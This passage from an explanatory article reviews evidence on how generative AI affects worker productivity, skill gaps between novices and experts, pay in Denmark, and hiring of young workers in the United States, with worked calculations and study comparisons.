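- Average with AI: (70.6 + 60) ÷ 2 = 65.3%
- Difference: 84.5 − 65.3 = 19.2 percentage points
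- Relative to those without AI: 19.2 ÷ 84.5 ≈ 23% less likely to be correct

A client might care more about the share of wrong answers, which rose from 15.5% to 34.7%, more than double.

The trained group did worst, which is odd because the training was supposed to help and slightly raised quality on the shoe project. Perhaps learning to write better prompts made people trust the answers more, which would fit with the trained group spending the least time on the case. But the difference in correct answers between the two AI groups is only marginally significant, so it could be chance.

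AI also made the recommendations more convincing, whether or not they named the right brand. Graders who did not know the right answer gave AI users higher scores for clarity, coherence and persuasiveness. This is close to Taylor's complaint about overconfident AI. Managers often judge junior colleagues' work by how well they argue for it, which would have been a poor guide here.

In February, Taylor also passed on a warning that people who have seen AI succeed start using it on tasks where it fails. The experiment doesn't test that explanation directly, because the consultants who got the business case had not done the shoe project. They may instead have wanted to finish sooner. They were free to move on early, and those with AI did so 7 to 12 minutes before the others, so they probably had time to go back to the interviews.

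### What one case can establish

A single case is enough to prove that the frontier exists. Skilled people did a realistic piece of their own work, and those randomly given AI did worse. But the case tells us almost nothing about how much of a consultant's work lies beyond the frontier, because the researchers deliberately chose a task that did. They chose the 18 shoe tasks because GPT-4 could do them, so the ratio of 18 to 1 doesn't show that AI helps with 95% of consulting.

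Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, wrote on his blog, One Useful Thing, that finding a task GPT-4 would fail "wasn't easy." That could mean such tasks were already rare in 2023, but the search was also limited to tasks that had one right answer, that consultants could finish in one sitting, and that most of them would get right without help. Those criteria excluded much of what consultants do, such as winning over a skeptical client across several months, whether or not AI is good at it.

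To measure how much of consultants' work lies outside the frontier, researchers would have to draw tasks at random from actual projects and test each with and without AI. They would also have to weight the results by their financial effect, since one wrong recommendation to a chief executive could cost more than a hundred better press releases would earn. They would have to keep repeating the study because each new model moves the frontier.

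## What later evidence says about who gains

"Less experienced" meant something different in each of the early studies. For the customer-service agents, it meant either fewer months on the job or a worse record over the previous three months. For the writers it meant a low grade on the first task, and for the consultants a low score on the baseline exercise. Of these, only months on the job measures experience in the ordinary sense. The writers had worked for about ten years on average, so a veteran grant writer who did poorly on the first half-hour task counted as weak.

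The people in each study had also met similar education or hiring standards. All the writers were college-educated, and all the consultants worked for one highly selective firm. None of the researchers compared college graduates with people who had only a high school education, or compared different occupations.

### Comparing people with different schooling

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, ran a randomized experiment to fill this gap. In late 2025, they recruited 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 through survey companies. The less-educated group had finished high school but less than half of any further degree, and the more-educated group had completed more than half of one. Each participant got an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, and had to work out the cause from several sources of information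 and write a reply proposing a solution. Some had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the rest worked alone. The best answers earned about $18, more than 15 hours' pay at the minimum wage, for about 20 minutes' work.

The scores below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread, with the less-educated group's average without AI set to zero.

| | Without AI | With AI |
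|---|---|---|
| Less education | 0 | 1.24 |
| More education | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 |

AI closed three-quarters of the gap in scores between more- and less-educated people. Less-educated people with the assistant also did far better than more-educated people without it. Regression to the mean cannot explain the narrowing, because luck on a first task does not affect a person's schooling. The gap also did not narrow simply because everyone reached the top mark, since scores with AI still varied a good deal. Some of the remaining gap may come from how people used the assistant, as the more educated were more likely to give it structured instructions.

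Cruces and colleagues then took the assistant away and asked everyone about the same problem. Less-educated people who had used AI scored slightly higher than those who had not, by 0.17 standard deviations, but still 0.20 below more-educated people who had used it. Using AI does not seem to have stopped them from understanding the problem. But the test came immediately afterward and covered the same problem, so it doesn't show that they would handle a different one any better.

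An earlier British experiment seems to contradict the Argentine one. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia asked 1,041 people of working age to clean up a rude and badly spelled email, judge two essays on universal basic income, and answer questions about a difficult text (*No Great Equalizer*, 2023). They encouraged about half of the participants to use ChatGPT and told the others not to. ChatGPT improved the answers on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 1.4 points on a five-point scale. Performance became more equal within occupations in most cases, but the gaps between occupations and between education levels did not narrow. The gap between younger and older people widened because older people gained less.

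The education result is weaker than it looks. Cruces and colleagues note that in the British experiment, people with more schooling did no better than the rest without AI, so there was no education gap for ChatGPT to close. That doesn't explain the age result. Older people may have had less practice with ChatGPT, which was then eight months old.

The evidence of narrowing in the British experiment comes from a measure of inequality that can fall even when the gaps between people stay the same. Haslberger and colleagues divided the spread of grades on each task by the average grade. If everyone's grade rises by 0.8 points, from an average of 3 to 3.8, and the spread stays at 1 point, this measure falls from 0.33 to 0.26. In the experiment, it fell on the email and the difficult text, where the average rose most, and increased on the essays, where the average rose least.

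The Argentine experiment is therefore the better evidence about education, but it covers only one task. Like the writing tasks, that task came with all the information participants needed.

### Averages across many studies

Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, combined the results of 45 studies of people using generative AI for real work tasks. Their preferred estimate is that generative AI raises productivity on a task by about 17%, close to the 15% for customer-service agents. They note that the economist Daron Acemoglu based a forecast for the whole economy on the average of just two studies, those of customer-service agents and writers. That average was 27%, so using 17% instead would cut this part of the forecast by more than a third.

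Even 17% may be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish a large effect than a disappointing one. A common sign of this is that imprecise studies report bigger effects than precise ones. Coupé and Wu checked for it by fitting a line to the results:

reported effect = a + b × standard error

The standard error is the typical size of a study's chance error, so *a* is the effect we would expect from a perfectly precise study. The estimate of *a* was 7.4%, but it rose to 16.7% when they used the square of the standard error, another common correction. The estimated benefit of AI therefore more than doubles depending on a technical choice about how publication bias works. Results also vary so much between studies that no average is much use for predicting what will happen in a particular job.

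Twenty-six of the papers had results on who gained most. In 16 of them, people with less skill or experience gained most. In six, the answer depended on the measure, and in the other four, the strongest workers gained at least as much as everyone else. A clear majority therefore supports skill compression, but this count gives equal weight to papers that allowed for regression to the mean and papers that ignored it.

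Who gains seems to depend on the kind of task. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) rated the tasks in these experiments on how much knowledge they required, how clear the goal was, how far they depended on other tasks and how much context they needed. They called a task complex if it was demanding in at least three of these ways. Novices tended to gain more on simple tasks, but the results for complex tasks were mixed. More than 70% of the experiments used simple tasks, so Taylor's caution about how researchers choose which jobs to study applies to who gains as well as to how much they gain.

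Otis and colleagues tested AI on a complex task, running a small business. In a field experiment in Kenya, they gave business owners an assistant built on GPT-4, which they could consult through WhatsApp for five months. Alex Imas reports in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the assistant had no significant effect on average, but that businesses that had been doing well improved by roughly 15%, while those that had been doing badly got 8% to 10% worse. Bad business advice can be harder to spot than a bad suggestion in customer service, where the agent can often see that it doesn't fit the customer's problem. A shopkeeper may not find out for months that advice about prices was bad, though a better shopkeeper is presumably better at ignoring it.

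### Conflicting results for programmers

Programmers are the most studied group, and the results for them conflict. Cui and colleagues analyzed three randomized experiments with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Those with an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, and junior developers gained more than senior ones. But Cruces and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of more than 160,000 developers by Daniotti and colleagues, which found the gains concentrated among experienced developers, with little sign of a benefit for those early in their careers.

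One possible reason is that an experiment puts the tool in people's hands, whereas in ordinary work they have to take it up and find good uses for it. Imas thinks this helps explain why experiments tend to favor the less skilled while data on actual use point the other way. In one survey he cites, managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line workers. Suppose AI raises a novice's output by 30% and a veteran's by 15%, but only a quarter of novices use it, compared with 60% of veterans:

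- Average gain for novices: 0.25 × 30% = 7.5%
- Average gain for veterans: 0.60 × 15% = 9%

The gap between the two groups widens even though each novice who uses the tool gains twice as much. Better training or requiring everyone to use the tool could narrow the gap instead.

Novices may also learn less when AI helps them. Imas describes an experiment in which Shen and Tamkin had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. On a quiz afterward, the AI group scored 50% and the others 67%, with the largest difference on finding and fixing errors. Engineers who handed the whole job to AI did worst, while those who asked it to explain things scored 65% or more. The customer-service agents, by contrast, kept some of their gains during AI outages. They had to read each suggestion and decide whether to send it to a waiting customer, which may have taught them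 more than accepting finished code would.

### Pay and hiring in Denmark

If AI makes workers so much more productive, it might also raise their pay. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, looked for this effect in Denmark, where they could link surveys of AI use to official records of earnings and hours. Their latest survey, from late 2024, covers 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including customer support, marketing and software development. They used difference-in-differences to compare workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who had not.

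Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported large benefits. Even in workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained people to use them, only 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In an experiment by the research group METR that Imas describes, 16 experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

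Most Danish users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work, which would explain why their hours did not change. Their pay might not change either if employers didn't notice the extra output or had no need to reward it.

One Danish result does fit the idea that AI helps people with less expertise. Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, especially to office work and IT support, which don't require formal credentials. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved than for other workers. Too few people moved to raise the average, and people who try new tools may be more likely to look for better jobs anyway.

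Humlum and Vestergaard also found that young people's employment had fallen in the Danish occupations most exposed to AI, those where it could do or speed up many of the tasks. But it had fallen no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the decline, because most other researchers have had to guess which employers were using AI. The comparison is imperfect, since about 40% of workers had used chatbots even where the employer did nothing to promote them. It would also miss any employer that stopped hiring because it expected to adopt AI later.

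### Young workers in the United States

The American evidence points the other way. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tracked between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month through ADP's payroll records. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. This is where their figure of 19% comes from:

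- More exposed: 100 → 89
- Less exposed: 100 → 110
- Shortfall: 1 − (89 ÷ 110) ≈ 19%

Close to half of the 19% gap comes from growth in other occupations, so jobs for young people in exposed occupations fell by less than 19%. The gap was 15% in July 2025. It comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs or resignations, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. Customer service, where novices had gained so much from an AI assistant, is one of the affected occupations. In payroll data reproduced by SIEPR, employment of the youngest representatives fell while that of older ones held steady or grew.

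The main objection to the AI explanation, from Iscenko and Millet (2026), is about timing. According to Brookings's summary, they argue that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and that rising interest rates fit the decline better than AI does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. They concede that some of the gap appeared before ChatGPT, that the gap shrinks when they account for education, and that it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. They describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

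Remote work is another possible cause. The economist David Deming argues in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) that junior employees are worth less to an employer when they work from home, and that remote hiring gives firms a wider choice of senior people. This probably isn't the full explanation either, because the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for remote work.

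In the same article, Humlum asks whether the companies using AI most are hiring fewer beginners, as they should be if AI were replacing them. But in a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the finance company Ramp and the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, entry-level headcount grew by 12% at the firms investing most in AI. Those firms may have been growing quickly anyway. *AI and Labor Markets* (Chandar, 2025) describes a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger that found the opposite at American firms whose job postings showed that they were adopting AI. These firms already differed somewhat from the others before adopting it, so neither comparison is decisive.

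The continued widening makes it harder to attribute the whole decline to interest rates or the aftermath of the pandemic. But the Danish result is strong evidence against AI explaining most of the decline through the end of 2024. It is much weaker evidence about 2025 and 2026, when most of the newer AI tools arrived.

### How a tool can help novices and reduce their numbers

A gain in novices' output and a fall in their employment are compatible, as Taylor conjectured in February. Imagine a call center that has to resolve 300 issues an hour. Its 80 veterans resolve 2.5 each, or 200 in total, and novices handle the other 100. An assistant then raises each novice's output from 1.5 to 2.0 and does nothing for the veterans:

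- Novices needed before: 100 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 67
- Novices needed after: 100 ÷ 2.0 = 50

Each remaining novice is a third more productive, but the center needs a quarter fewer of them. Turnover is so high that it can make this cut by leaving vacancies unfilled, without firing anyone. If better service brings in 10% more issues, novices have 130 to handle and the center needs 65 of them, almost as many as before. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the researchers behind the customer-service study saying firms may hire more novices or look for "more powerful AI systems that replace labor altogether."

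AI may also take over the beginners' tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that it is better at replacing codified knowledge, such as that in textbooks and written procedures, than the tacit knowledge people pick up from experience. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little experience. Employment of the young has fallen in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while employment of experienced workers has grown faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. But the customer-service assistant seems to have picked up some of the best agents' tacit knowledge from the company's records of their chats. Experienced workers whose work leaves a similar record may be less safe than these employment figures suggest.

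The early studies could not have detected a fall in hiring. The two experiments measured the output of a fixed group of people, and the customer-service study compared agents who all served the same company. If that company had recruited fewer people, comparing agents with and without the assistant would not have revealed it. To measure an effect on hiring, researchers would need to compare whole firms over several years. Chandar suggests that an AI company could offer discounts to randomly chosen firms and track whom they hire.

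### From suggesting replies to doing the work

In the early studies, AI only supplied text for a person to use or ignore. AI agents can now take an assignment, work through the steps and return a finished product. In March 2026, Imas wrote that agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code were automating programming tasks that people had done by hand only weeks before, but that it was too early for their effects to appear in the productivity figures.

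Jason Furman used to run the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which had about 35 people, from recent college graduates to senior academics. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he says he believes about ten people with AI could now do most of what it did. He would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems" of late 2026 over 20 staff members who had or were working toward doctorates. Many of his former colleagues disagreed, and this is one person's judgment about an office he knows well, not a measurement. But his claim is very different from that of the 2023 studies, where AI made junior staff better at their jobs.

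The sizes of the 2023 gains are therefore out of date, and the pattern of who gains may be too. Cruces and colleagues mention a model by Benzell and Myers (2026) in which better AI can first narrow the gap between workers and later widen it, or the reverse, depending on how people's skills at different tasks are correlated. When an agent does the whole task, the person mostly chooses the assignment and checks the result. Suppose an agent finishes 20 assignments and makes a serious mistake in five of them. A veteran catches four of the mistakes and a novice catches two, so experience matters a lot, because the veteran passes on one faulty piece of work and the novice three. If a better agent makes only one mistake in 20 assignments, the same veteran passes on 0.2 faulty pieces on average and the novice 0.6. The two are then nearly interchangeable, but the employer also has less reason to pay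 either of them to check.
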